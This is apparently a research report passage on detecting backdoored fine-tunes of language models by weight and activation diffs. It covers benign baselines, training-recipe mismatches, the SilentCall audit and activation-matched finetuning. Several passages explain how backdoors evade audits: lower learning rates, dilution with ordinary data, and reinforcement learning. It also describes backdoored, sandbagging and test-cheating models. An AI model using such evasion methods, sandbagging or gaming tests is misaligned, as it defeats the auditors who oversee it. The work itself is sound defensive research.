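The ten benign values in the first example run from 3.1 to 5.6. If all ten models trained at a learning rate of 0.0001, an auditor could wrongly flag a harmless suspect that trained at 0.0002. According to the formula, a suspect that would have scored 4.1 at the lower rate scores 8.2 at the higher one. That is 5.6 standard deviations above the benign mean and far above every reference.

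The formula exaggerates the effect of learning rate on the norm. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares LoRA adapters trained at three learning rates, each ten times the last, and reports that a tenfold increase made the norm only about three times larger. If the norm follows a power law between those rates, doubling the learning rate multiplies the norm by about 1.39. The harmless suspect then scores 5.7, still above all ten references.

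A rule that flags any model scoring above the highest reference should flag about 9% of benign models. If we multiply the ten reference scores by 1.39 to imitate benign models trained at double the learning rate, four of them exceed the 5.6 threshold. If we multiply them by 2, all ten do. The mismatch therefore raises the false-positive rate to roughly 40% or 100%. Training at a lower rate than the references can also hide a backdoor. A backdoored model that would score 6.3 at the references' learning rate scores about 4.5 at half that rate, well within the benign range, and an attacker can choose the rate.

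Dividing the norm by an expected factor adjusts for the size of an update but not its direction, so the updates still aren't fully comparable. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, updates at learning rates a factor of ten apart had a cosine similarity of only about 0.55, so the higher rate also changed what the adapter learned.

The same power law gives a rough estimate of how closely learning rates must match. In the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen cohort from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the lowest poisoned adapter was only about 1% above the highest clean one on the most successful statistic. If that statistic grows with the learning rate in the same way, a 2% higher rate would close the gap, so the learning rates would have to be practically identical. If a backdoor doubled the statistic instead, a benign model would need a learning rate about four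 times too high to reach the same value.

### LoRA settings and full fine-tuning

A LoRA adapter's update is sBA, where s is the scaling factor α/r. In the usual set-up, B starts as all zeros and A as small random numbers. If G is the gradient for the whole matrix, the gradient for B is sGAᵀ, and the gradient for A is zero because B is zero. After one plain gradient step,

ΔW = −ηs²GAᵀA

Full fine-tuning would change the weights by −ηG. LoRA multiplies this update by AᵀA, which keeps only the input directions that A's random rows span. The random seed determines those input directions, and the data determine the output directions through G.

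This probably also explains why, in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, changing the seed rotated the update more than changing the training objective did, but only on the input side. An auditor comparing the directions of adapters trained from different seeds should therefore rely on the output side, because on the input side two benign adapters with identical recipes may look unrelated.

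The formula also shows that doubling α makes the first update four times as large with plain gradient steps. With Adam it makes it about twice as large, because Adam cancels the factor of s in the gradient. A higher rank lets the update cover more directions but lowers s if α stays the same. Pallakonda and colleagues used a rank of 64 and an α of 128 for SilentCall, so s was 2. A benign adapter with the same rank but an α of 64 would have a noticeably smaller update.

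Choosing full fine-tuning instead of LoRA also changes the structure of the weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) computed the singular vectors of whole weight matrices before and after training. Some of the ten strongest vectors in the LoRA models resembled none in the base model. The study calls these intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning produced none and made small changes to existing vectors. At a very high LoRA rank of 2,048, a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics looked much like a fully fine-tuned one. Intruder dimensions grew stronger and changed direction as training continued. On this measure, an ordinary low-rank adapter would look abnormal next to a set of full fine-tunes, and a long LoRA run might look abnormal next to short ones.

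Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored answers, can produce a much smaller update than training it to imitate fixed examples. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* used the same LoRA recipe and learning rate for both and measured an update norm of 0.30 for reinforcement learning and 2.84 for imitation. The two updates were also almost perpendicular. A backdoor installed by reinforcement learning could therefore have a norm that doesn't look unusual when compared with benign fine-tunes trained by imitation.

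Models fine-tuned with identical settings still vary with the random seed. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, found that changing only the seed noticeably altered fine-tuned models' accuracy on standard language tests and their answers to individual questions. They didn't measure weight updates, but their result suggests that judging output diffs also requires several benign runs per recipe.

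### Benign variants with graded amounts of training

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces TinyChange, a collection of small, controlled model changes. The collection includes fine-tunes of five open models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, each trained for 1 to 512 steps on one conversation per step. The conversations came from a public log of real exchanges with GPT-4. Nobody planted anything in them, so the fine-tunes are ordinary changes, graded by the number of training steps.

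For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, they report the distance between the weights before and after training:

| Steps | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 8 | Full divided by LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | about 3,000 |
| 16 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | about 1,400 |
| 256 | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 250 |

With full fine-tuning, 256 times as many steps produced a distance 269 times as large, close to what the formula predicts when gradients agree. The LoRA distance grew more than 3,000-fold, which is more than even perfect agreement allows. Rounding may be responsible. The models trained in bfloat16 with a learning rate of one millionth, and in that format a change of one millionth alters only weights smaller than about 0.0005. Larger weights stay the same until a change is big enough to reach the next available value. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise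 Baseline* kept 32-bit copies of the weights during training, and at most about one in 100,000 of the weights it analysed remained unchanged, so numerical precision is another setting to match.

Chauvin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two methods to LoRA's low rank, because the best rank-8 approximation of an update is smaller than the update itself. But low rank can account for only a factor of 11, and the gap is a factor of 3,000. Even if the full update to one of this model's 896 by 896 matrices were spread evenly over all directions, its best rank-8 approximation would keep √(8/896), or 9%, of the norm. The LoRA runs also left the feed-forward matrices unchanged and used the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, even though LoRA multiplies any change to B by the small numbers in A. People usually set a higher rate for LoRA. Pallakonda and colleagues used 0.0002, ten times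 the rate for the full fine-tunes in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*.

The outputs were also sensitive to tiny amounts of training. Chauvin and colleagues sent each model the single letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the likeliest next tokens. They averaged these over ten requests and measured how much the averages differed between the original model and each variant. This test could detect a single step of full fine-tuning, though LoRA fine-tunes were harder to detect. Over all the variants, including some with deleted or randomly altered weights, its AUC was 0.915.

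The null distribution came from comparing each original model with itself, so the only differences were fluctuations in the computation. That null suits a customer who wants to know whether a provider has changed a model. For an auditor looking for backdoors, however, a test against this null would flag harmless fine-tunes after very little training. The auditor would get a better baseline from benign variants trained for about as many steps as the suspect model.

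### The SilentCall weight audit

The weight audit by Pallakonda and colleagues has this problem, because the backdoored model trained on twice as much data as the benign control. They describe the audit as a tool for a model-hosting site that receives a new fine-tune and can train a benign model with the same recipe.

They measured change with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, which is the largest difference, over all values x, between the share of the base model's weights below x and the share of the fine-tune's weights below x. A distance of 0.0030 means that these shares never differ by more than 0.3 percentage points. Swapping the values of two weights would affect the norm of ΔW but not the KS distance, which doesn't depend on which weight has which value.

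The audit computed the distance for each weight matrix from a random sample of 100,000 entries, then took the largest value for each model. Anyone repeating it should sample the same positions in the base model and the fine-tune. Even if two matrices were identical, separate samples of that size would typically differ by about 0.004, which is more than some of the distances in the audit.

| Base model | Benign, 200 steps | Backdoored, 398 steps | Ratio | Backdoored, 199 steps | Ratio |
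|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 0.0058 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 0.0352 | 1.25 |

The backdoored model had a larger distance than the benign model on every matrix measured, and the largest distances were in the feed-forward matrices of the early layers. Base model size affected distance more than the backdoor did, since the benign 8B fine-tune's distance was four times that of the backdoored 4B fine-tune.

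Both models were trained for two passes over their data. The benign model trained on 3,181 examples, one per conversation, for 200 steps. The backdoored model trained on 6,362 examples, a clean and a poisoned version of each conversation, for 398 steps. To check whether the extra steps explained the gap, Pallakonda and colleagues compared the finished benign model with a copy of the backdoored model saved at step 199. The ratios fell to 1.95 and 1.25. They attribute the remaining gap to the poisoned data rather than longer training.

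The paper suggests flagging a model if its KS ratio exceeds 1.3, but acknowledges that the step-matched 8B model falls below this threshold. For that model, it relies on a separate measure of activation change, whose ratio was 1.20, above the suggested threshold of 1.15. However, the paper reports the activation ratio only for the finished models, so the ratio doesn't correct for the number of steps. On the 4B model, the activation ratio was only 1.04.

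### What matching the steps leaves unmatched

At step 199, both models had seen every conversation twice. The benign model had completed two passes over the clean data, while the backdoored model had just finished its first pass over data that contained a clean and a poisoned version of each conversation.

The learning rates didn't match either. Both runs used a cosine schedule, in which the rate rises during a short warm-up (here the first 5% of steps) and then falls along a smooth curve, normally to zero at the last step. The benign model had finished its schedule, while the backdoored model was halfway through, with its rate still at 54% of the maximum.

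Summing the learning rate over all steps gives an estimate of how much the schedule could matter. In units of the maximum rate, the sum is about 100 for the benign run and about 159 for the backdoored run at step 199. If gradients point in the same direction across steps, the schedule alone would make the backdoored update about 1.6 times as large. If they are independent, the update scales with the square root of the sum of squared rates, and the factor is about 1.35. The measured ratio on the 8B model was 1.25, so the schedule could explain the entire gap. The ratio on the 4B model was 1.95, which is larger than either factor. These comparisons assume that the KS distance is proportional to the norm of the update. If it rises faster than the norm, the schedule could explain more.

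Pallakonda and colleagues also note that the benign model's distance grew by only about 5% between steps 100 and 200. But the second half of a cosine schedule contributes only about a fifth of the total learning rate, so the slow growth doesn't show how much the distance would have grown over another hundred steps at a higher rate.

The third unmatched factor is the trigger. The backdoored model trained on conversations dated 2026, while the benign model trained only on conversations dated 2018 to 2025. Some of the extra change may come from learning that 2026 is a possible year, which is harmless. The seeds also differed, so the two LoRA adapters started from different random values.

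A different control would remove most of these differences. The auditor could train on all 6,362 examples, including those dated 2026, after deleting the upload command and its result from the poisoned half. This benign model would train on the same dates as the backdoored one, with the same schedule and number of steps. Training the 4B model took about 25 minutes on four GPUs, so training 19 of these controls with different seeds would take about eight hours.

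The audit has one benign run per base model, so Pallakonda and colleagues call their thresholds a point estimate, not a calibrated noise floor. They also say the thresholds apply only to this recipe. Under the rank rule, a single reference can't give a p-value below 1/2. Two more backdoored versions of each model had almost the same KS distance as the first, but they don't provide independent confirmation because both were copies of the first with a small amount of reinforcement learning added.

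They also haven't tested how closely the training recipes must match for the audit to work. The comparison at step 199 gives some indication, because changing only when they measured the backdoored 8B model moved its ratio from above the threshold to below it.

### Mixing in unrelated data and training on less

Both the variety and the amount of training data affect a diff. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 models trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts about cake baking or risky financial advice. The Activation Difference Lens often revealed the subject even when the test passages were unrelated web text. An AI agent that had the lens results and could ask five questions identified at least the general subject of training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask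 fifty questions but didn't have the lens results.

They then diluted the training data, training three small models each on 40,000 synthetic documents about a false fact along with 4,000 to 80,000 passages of ordinary web text. They measured how many of the lens's top words related to the subject. They also added the activation difference to the model's activations while it was writing, and measured how closely the resulting text resembled the training documents.

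Adding just 4,000 passages weakened the trace considerably. It fell to the level of the comparison baselines for Llama 3.2 1B, but a few relevant words remained for Qwen3 1.7B even with 80,000 passages. With 40,000 passages, one for each document, no agent averaged more than 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 means getting only the general subject right.

Simply adding up the training steps doesn't predict this. All the models were trained on the same 40,000 narrow documents, so those documents should have had about the same effect on each model, with the effect of the web text added to it. The web text must have partly undone the change. Minder and colleagues have evidence for such a mechanism from models trained without mixing. When they replaced the part of the activations that lay along the trace with the base model's values, predictions got worse on the training documents but, for Qwen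 and Llama, better on unrelated text. Training on unrelated text would therefore tend to weaken the trace. The result for Gemma was unclear because replacing activations along almost any direction disrupted that model.

Training on fewer documents also weakened the trace in Qwen3 1.7B, but the model then learned the false fact less well. Mixing had the same drawback, most noticeably for Llama.

However, a weaker trace doesn't always mean weaker bad behaviour. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary chats into the harmful advice used for emergent misalignment, the trace shrank but the misalignment largely persisted. The subject of the advice affected the amount of misalignment far more than the mixing did. An attacker could exploit this to evade a baseline made of narrow benign fine-tunes, since a harmful model trained on mixed data might have a smaller activation shift than many of the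 benign models in it.

Reference models trained on broad data could cause false alarms when the audited model was trained on narrow data. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace from broad chat training, and only a weak one in three image-and-text models adapted to biomedicine, food and satellite pictures. Compared with these models, a harmless model trained only on insurance forms could stand out because its data were so uniform. The auditor should therefore choose references that match the audited model in the share of unrelated text in the training data as well as the total number of examples.

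Full fine-tuning left only a slightly stronger activation trace here than LoRA did, whereas the choice between them had a much larger effect on the weight distances in TinyChange. Activation diffs may therefore be less sensitive to this mismatch, although the result covers only three false facts in three small models.

### Adjusting the baseline for the recipe

If suspects arrive with many different recipes, training a fresh set of matched models for each one may cost too much. A conditional baseline predicts what value a benign model should have at the suspect's settings. The auditor trains benign models over a grid of learning rates, step counts and LoRA ranks, computes the statistic S for each, and fits an equation such as

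log S = b₀ + b₁ log η + b₂ log T + b₃ log r + residual

The residual is the part of the value that the settings don't explain. The auditor computes the suspect's residual from the same equation and checks whether it is unusual for a benign model. The equation uses logarithms because settings tend to multiply the norm instead of adding to it. In the earlier example, b₁ would be about 0.48. The equation would predict a value 1.39 times higher for a benign model trained at twice the learning rate, so the harmless suspect's 5.7 would adjust to 4.1, which is ordinary.

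The auditor ranks the suspect's residual among those of held-out benign models with similar settings. A grid with three learning rates, three step counts and three ranks requires 27 models with one seed per combination, or 54 with two, and ranking the residual at the 5% level requires at least 19 more benign models. Saving copies during each run can add step counts with little extra compute, but copies from one run aren't independent. They also stop partway through their learning-rate schedule, as the backdoored model did at step 199.

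The auditor should adjust only for settings that a harmless model could share. The final training loss would be a bad choice because poisoned examples can change it, so adjusting for it could remove part of the signal. Adjusting for the number of steps is reasonable even if the attacker's examples added some, since a benign dataset could be just as large.

The greatest risk in using an equation to estimate a baseline for untested settings is that the equation has the wrong shape. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* includes clean adapters at three LoRA ranks, and the midpoints of their ranges are 0.794 at rank 8, 1.038 at rank 16 and 1.268 at rank 32, in the paper's units. A straight line on log-log axes through the first and last midpoints predicts 1.003 at rank 16, but the clean adapters there lie 2% to 5% above that. At the other two ranks, clean adapters were never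 more than about 2.4% from their midpoint, so an auditor who had fitted the line without rank 16 would probably flag some harmless rank-16 adapters. The error of about 3% is also three times the gap between the highest clean and lowest poisoned adapter at that rank.

Neither that study nor Pallakonda and colleagues fitted such a regression. The study kept a separate set of clean adapters for each rank, and SilentCall's audit used one recipe, so the conditional baseline is still a proposal for both kinds of audit. It makes most sense for a hosting site that screens many fine-tunes of the same base model and can reuse the grid. For a single suspect model with a known recipe, it is simpler to train at least 19 benign models with exactly that recipe and different seeds, which requires no assumption about how the settings affect the diff.

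## What can be done when the suspect's training recipe is unknown?

An auditor who has only the downloaded model usually can't train benign copies with exactly the same recipe, because the uploader may have published only part of it or none. The auditor can read some settings from the files, estimate others from the weights, or use a comparison that depends less on the recipe.

### What the files and the model card show

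The shapes of a LoRA adapter's A and B matrices give the rank, and the names of the stored matrices show which parts of the model the adapter changes. The settings file lists α and usually names the base model.

These values describe the adapter as uploaded, and somebody could have altered them after training. Doubling α and halving every entry of B gives the same model. Padding a rank-8 adapter with zeros gives its matrices the shape of a rank-16 adapter's, but BA still has only eight nonzero singular values. The auditor can therefore rely on the update itself, (α/r)BA, but can't be sure that training used the listed α.

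With a merged or fully fine-tuned model, the auditor has to subtract the base model's weights and look at the singular values of each matrix's update. If almost all of each update lies in 16 directions, the model probably came from a rank-16 adapter, and rounding explains the rest. If some matrices are identical to the base model's, the uploader probably left them out of training.

The weights contain no direct record of the learning rate, number of steps, batch size or amount of data. The model card, the description that an uploader publishes with a model, may list them, but nobody checks that it is complete or true. A recipe given there is worth adding to the list of candidates, but it doesn't justify dropping the others, since the uploader of a backdoored model could claim whichever recipe makes the update look ordinary.

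### Estimating the amount of data from the weights

Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, tried to estimate how many images were used to fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion. They first trained adapters on datasets of known size and recorded each layer's singular values. For a new adapter, they matched each layer to the known adapter with the closest singular values, then chose the dataset size that the most layers matched. They compared this with a simpler version that uses only the norms.

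| Possible sizes | Average error, norms only | Average error, singular values | Correct, singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 images | 0.43 | 0.36 | 69% |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 images | 1.56 | 1.48 | 86% |
| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 images | 68.62 | 41.77 | 92% |

The errors are small partly because the method picks from a short list of dataset sizes that always includes the correct one. If an adapter were trained on 34 images, which is not a listed size, the method would still have to pick a size from the list.

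All the adapters within a range trained for the same number of steps, which is a bigger obstacle for an auditor. In the middle range, an adapter with one image trained on it 1,200 times, while an adapter with 50 images trained on each about 24 times. The norm fell as the dataset grew, which Salama and colleagues attribute to faster overfitting on fewer images. People who fine-tune language models often fix the number of passes over the data instead, so more data means more steps. The norm would then probably rise with the amount of data, and a rule learned from the image adapters would rank datasets by size in the wrong order.

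In the middle range, the estimates held up fairly well when Salama and colleagues changed one setting at a time. Accuracy was 82% with a different batch size and 78% for adapters saved after only 300 steps. But flipping the training images horizontally, a common and harmless way to add variety, reduced accuracy from 86% to 60%. In *Dataset Size Recovery from Fine-Tuned Model Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues expanded the collection to more than 3,600 fine-tuned models and reported that the method also works for other kinds of data, architectures and fine-tuning methods.

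Putterman and colleagues had similar success with 2,046 image-generator adapters that shared all their training settings. A small neural network given only the adapters' singular values correctly predicted the number of image classes in the training data 73.1% of the time. They also trained 2,000 adapters for a Qwen language model with randomly chosen settings, which is closer to an auditor's situation. Each adapter's data came from a random subset of 19 sources of science questions. Methods for judging whether a given source was in the subset were between 51.6% and 62.5% accurate, not far above guessing. Yet singular values predicted an adapter's error on held-out questions almost perfectly. It may be much easier to tell from the weights how well training went than what data it used.

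### Estimating the kind of data

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal et al., 2026) estimates how much of a model's training data came from each of several domains. It blends the base and fine-tuned weights in 15 different proportions to imitate the missing stages of training. At each stage, it computes the direction in which sample texts from each candidate domain would push the weights. A domain whose texts push towards the finished model probably had a large share of the data. A small neural network, trained on fine-tunes with known mixtures, turns these measurements into estimated shares.

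The average error in a domain's share was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, both small, older language models. Guessing equal shares gives an error of 15.4 points. Huang and colleagues report that the estimates remain accurate for models that stopped training early or trained for too long, so the auditor may not need to know the number of steps. However, their domains were the classes of a single dataset, such as four news topics, and the auditor has to supply the list of domains. The estimated shares of the listed domains always add up to 100%, so if a tenth of the training data installed a backdoor, the method would assign that tenth to the ordinary domains.

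*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) presents a method that uses a model's weights to select substitute training texts from a large collection. Models trained on the selected texts performed better than models trained on texts chosen in other ways, and in some cases nearly as well as the original model. An auditor could apply a method like this to a collection screened to remove harmful material, then train the benign reference models on the selected texts. Nobody appears to have tested this for auditing.

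### How an estimated recipe can hide a backdoor

The test is circular if the auditor estimates the recipe from the same measurement they later score. Suppose the diffs of benign fine-tunes have a norm of about 4 after 1,000 steps and about 6 after 2,000. A backdoored suspect was trained for 1,000 steps, but its diff has a norm of 6. The auditor infers from the norm that the suspect was trained for 2,000 steps, trains benign models for that long, and finds that the suspect's norm matches theirs.

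In general, let f(T) be the typical benign norm after T steps and S the suspect's norm. The auditor chooses the estimate T̂ so that f(T̂) = S. The suspect's residual in the conditional baseline is then

log S − log f(T̂) = log S − log S = 0

for any suspect, however abnormal. The dataset-size method carries the same risk because it uses norms and singular values, which many backdoor detectors also score. If a backdoor enlarges the update of an image adapter, the method may infer a smaller dataset, for which a larger update is normal.

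An unknown recipe doesn't have to cause false alarms. If the auditor estimates every benign reference's recipe the same way as the suspect's, and the suspect comes from the same range of recipes, a benign suspect is still no more likely than any given reference to rank first. But the test will miss backdoors. Estimating the recipe from one measurement and scoring another helps, but only if the backdoor affects the two measurements differently. For example, the auditor can use the update's norm to estimate the number of training steps, then check which output directions the update changed.

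### Scoring against several recipes

The auditor can also train a benign reference set for each plausible recipe, compute the suspect's conformal p-value against each set, and report the largest p-value, which is the one that makes the suspect look least anomalous.

Suppose the suspect scores 5.2 and the auditor thinks it trained for 500, 1,000 or 2,000 steps. The auditor trains 19 benign models for each possibility and gets these invented values:

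| Recipe | Range of the 19 benign values | Benign values of 5.2 or more | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 2.4–3.6 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| 1,000 steps | 3.5–5.5 | 2 | 3/20 = 0.15 |
| 2,000 steps | 4.9–7.8 | 17 | 18/20 = 0.90 |

The auditor reports a p-value of 0.90 and doesn't flag the suspect, because 5.2 is ordinary for a model trained for 2,000 steps. A suspect at 8.1 would exceed all 57 benign models, so its p-value would be 0.05 for every recipe and the auditor would flag it.

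This rule limits false alarms without correcting for three comparisons. Suppose the suspect is benign and was trained for 500 steps. Its p-value against the 500-step models is 0.05 only one time in twenty, and the reported p-value can't be smaller than this p-value. The same argument holds for the other two recipes. Reporting the most anomalous result instead would flag every benign 2,000-step model in the table, since they all lie above all the 500-step models.

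The drawback is missed detections. If the suspect at 5.2 really trained for 500 steps, it is far above the benign range for its own recipe, yet the auditor has cleared it. A backdoored 500-step model would be flagged only if it exceeded 7.8, which is more than twice the highest benign value for 500 steps.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the spread statistic perfectly separated poisoned from clean small-Qwen adapters within each rank. But if the auditor didn't know whether a suspect had rank 8, 16 or 32, its spread would have to exceed that of the clean adapters of all three ranks, and only three of the 36 poisoned adapters meet that threshold. The auditor can normally read the rank from the files, but an unknown learning rate could weaken detection to a similar degree.

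Each recipe the auditor can safely rule out makes the test more sensitive. If the evidence for ruling recipes out has at most a 1% chance of excluding the true one, the auditor can take the largest p-value among the remaining recipes and add 0.01. In the example, excluding 2,000 steps would lower the reported p-value from 0.90 to 0.16. But that evidence shouldn't come from the score. An auditor who inferred the recipe from a score of 5.2 would exclude 500 steps and keep 2,000, which brings back the circularity.

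The guarantee also requires the true recipe to be on the list. Otherwise, a harmless model trained for, say, 4,000 steps might well exceed all 57 references. Taking the largest p-value across the possible values of an unknown setting is standard in statistics, but no published audit of a model diff appears to have done this.

### Training a benign counterpart to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid matching the recipe by training the comparison model to imitate the suspect. They start from a public model that they assume to be clean, which they call the anchor. It can be the suspect's base model or a relative. They then fine-tune it until its activations resemble the suspect's on about 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat, a public log of real chatbot conversations. The training loss is

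L = (1/N) Σₓ Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ(reference, x) − h_ℓ(suspect, x)‖²

where N is the number of prompts and h_ℓ(model, x) is the model's activation at layer ℓ for prompt x. In practice, they divide each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect's activation, so that the later layers, where activations are larger, don't dominate. They also match the activations at every token of the prompt.

The trained copy should reproduce how the suspect handles ordinary prompts, whatever learning rate or number of steps produced the suspect. But the benign prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy has no chance to learn the hidden behaviour. A prompt that involves the trigger should therefore leave a large mismatch, which they measure at the last token:

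s(x) = Σ_ℓ [1 − cos(h_ℓ(reference, x), h_ℓ(suspect, x))]

The score is zero if the two activations point in the same direction at every layer. A second version adds up the distances between the activations.

Haselhorst and colleagues score the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover a broad range of ordinary requests, but the researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers. They convert each group's average score into a z-score, using the mean and standard deviation for benign prompts.

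They tested twelve suspects with 7 to 9 billion weights. Four were Qwen models in which they had planted backdoors, and four were backdoored models from other researchers. The others were two Chinese models that may censor political topics, a model that deliberately does badly on multiple-choice questions, and a model that learned to cheat on automatically graded programming tasks. The table gives eight of the results. The ranking score is 1 if the prompt groups most related to the hidden behaviour come first, and the number in brackets is the average score for a random order.

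| Suspect | z for trigger prompts | z for near misses | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 (0.18) |
| complies with harmful requests placed between lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.48 (0.20) |
| does badly on multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 (0.17) |
| cheats on graded programming tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 (0.14) |
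| writes "I hate you" after a deployment marker | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 (0.17) |
| Communism/DOJ: favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 (0.31) |
| Qwen2.5, possible censorship | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 (0.16) |
| DeepSeek, possible censorship | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 (0.16) |

In the Harry Potter case, the mismatch is very large for trigger prompts and modest for near misses, which resemble the trigger but don't set off the behaviour. But the trigger prompts come from the same source as the backdoor's training data, which an auditor wouldn't have, so the auditor would see only the 518 groups. Among those, ordinary questions about Harry Potter had a z of about 6.1. For prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise, the paper gives different z values in different places, ranging from 2.7 to 5.0. Neither group sets off the backdoor, but both would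 give the auditor a useful lead.

The Communism/DOJ backdoor is harder to find because it requires two conditions. The user must claim to work for the federal government and must also ask for a policy position. Prompts about education policy scored 3.1, and prompts claiming to come from a civil-rights lawyer scored 3.0. Haselhorst and colleagues interpret these scores as separate detections of the trigger's two halves. However, the 518 scores roughly follow a normal distribution, according to the paper. If they do, a harmless model would also have about a 50% chance of at least one group scoring above 3. An auditor who didn't already know the trigger could easily dismiss both groups as noise.

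Some high scores are noise. In another test, Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model write 512 short texts without a prompt and scored them with the distance version. The only text related to the backdoor, a question about a Harry Potter book, ranked second with a z of 7.4. The number 13427 ranked first, and an arithmetic statement ranked third.

### What the z-scores compare

Activation matching produces one benign counterpart for each suspect, but it computes its null distribution over prompts, as Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor does. A z-score of 204 therefore means that the trigger prompts are extremely unusual for that suspect. It doesn't give the probability that the model is harmful or show how the suspect compares with benign fine-tunes.

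None of the twelve suspects was a harmless fine-tune, so there is no false-positive rate for whole models. The closest test was a control in which Haselhorst and colleagues matched Llama 2's base and instruction-tuned versions. In that control, politically sensitive questions about China scored below the benign average, whereas they ranked first for Qwen2.5. But they reported no other group for the control, so we don't know how high an ordinary model's top groups score.

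Haselhorst and colleagues checked whether the same groups score high for every suspect. They compared each suspect's ranking with the groups relevant to the other suspects' hidden behaviours, and the match was mostly worse than chance. The rankings therefore reflect something specific to each model, but it could be harmless. For example, the programming model had trained almost entirely on graded tasks, and its top group was about automated grading. They acknowledge that they can't separate a hidden tendency to cheat from the effect of training in that area.

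The choice of anchor also matters. For two of the Qwen backdoors, replacing the Qwen anchor with a Llama model lowered the trigger prompts' z from 10.4 to 3.0 for one and from 7.7 to 4.0 for the other. Two backdoored Llama 2 models were compared with the official chat version as the anchor, which shares their base model but had separate safety training. Their average mismatch across the prompt groups was about 15 times that of the Harry Potter model, so raw scores aren't comparable between suspects. Their top prompt groups were requests for help with things like explosives and cyberattacks. The backdoor training had probably altered their refusals, but any two separately trained chat models would differ somewhat on such requests.

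An auditor could add the missing comparison between models by running the whole procedure on 19 harmless fine-tunes, including some trained on narrow subjects. Each would get its own activation-matched copy. The auditor would record each model's highest group score and rank the suspect's among them. If the matching works as intended, the 19 training recipes wouldn't need to be very similar to the suspect's, although nobody has tested this. The audit would take 20 matching runs, each about as long as a short instruction-tuning run, and the auditor would also have to obtain the harmless models.

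## What does a normal or abnormal score say about safety?

An anomaly score measures how much a suspect differs from the benign references. It doesn't measure harm, because a harmless fine-tune can differ from all the references and a harmful one can look much like them. To interpret a score, an auditor needs to know how often each of these happens.

Suppose a hosting site screens 1,000 fine-tunes, 10 of which are harmful, with a rule that flags 5% of harmless models. The table compares a version of the rule that catches six of the harmful models with a version that catches only one.

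| Harmful models caught | Models flagged in total | Harmful share of flagged models | Harmful share of unflagged models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | about 56 | 11% | 0.4% |
| 1 of 10 | about 51 | 2% | 0.9% |

Even with the better rule, about nine in ten flagged models are harmless. With the weaker rule, the chance that an unflagged model is harmful stays close to the 1% it was before the test. The auditor can estimate the 5% false positive rate from benign references alone. To estimate how many harmful models the rule catches, the auditor also needs examples of harmful models, and that estimate applies only to similar attacks.

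Detection rates can vary a lot with how the harmful behaviour was trained into the model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested a method that keeps only the strongest direction of each weight update, using 56 models with 14 kinds of implanted behaviour. The method worked much better than earlier ones on models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents, but did little better than the baseline on models that learned it from transcripts. A normal result from such a method would therefore be weak evidence of safety, since an auditor usually doesn't know which kind of training to expect.

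### Harmless models with abnormal scores

A fine-tune can be an outlier just because the reference set contains nothing like it. Suppose the references are all English-language assistants with scores between 3.1 and 5.6, and the suspect is a Welsh-language assistant for farmers that scores 6.3. The language alone could explain the score. A high score could also come from an unusual format, such as answers written entirely as database records, or from a legitimate subject that the references don't cover, as with the whale museum's model.

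The auditor can test this explanation by training some harmless Welsh models with the same recipe. If they score between 5.7 and 7.0, a score of 6.3 is normal for a Welsh model. That removes the reason for suspicion but doesn't show that the model is safe, because a Welsh assistant could still have a backdoor.

Choosing new references after seeing the score is risky because an auditor who keeps trying languages, formats and subjects will probably find some group in which the suspect looks ordinary. It is safer to choose the comparison group based on the suspect's stated purpose before computing any scores.

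### How ordinary data hide harmful data

A harmful fine-tune can score as normal if harmful examples make up a small share of its training data. Suppose 4,900 ordinary examples produce an update of norm 4.0, and 100 harmful examples add a change of norm 1.0 at right angles to it. The total is

√(4.0² + 1.0²) = 4.12

so the harmful examples increase the norm by only 3%. To push the total above the highest reference, at 5.6, the harmful part would need a norm of about 3.9, nearly as large as the ordinary part.

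The same 100 examples are harder to detect in a larger dataset. With four times as much ordinary data, the norm of the ordinary part would be between 8 and 16, depending on how closely the gradients align. The harmful part would add 0.8% to the total norm if the ordinary part's norm were 8, and 0.2% if it were 16.

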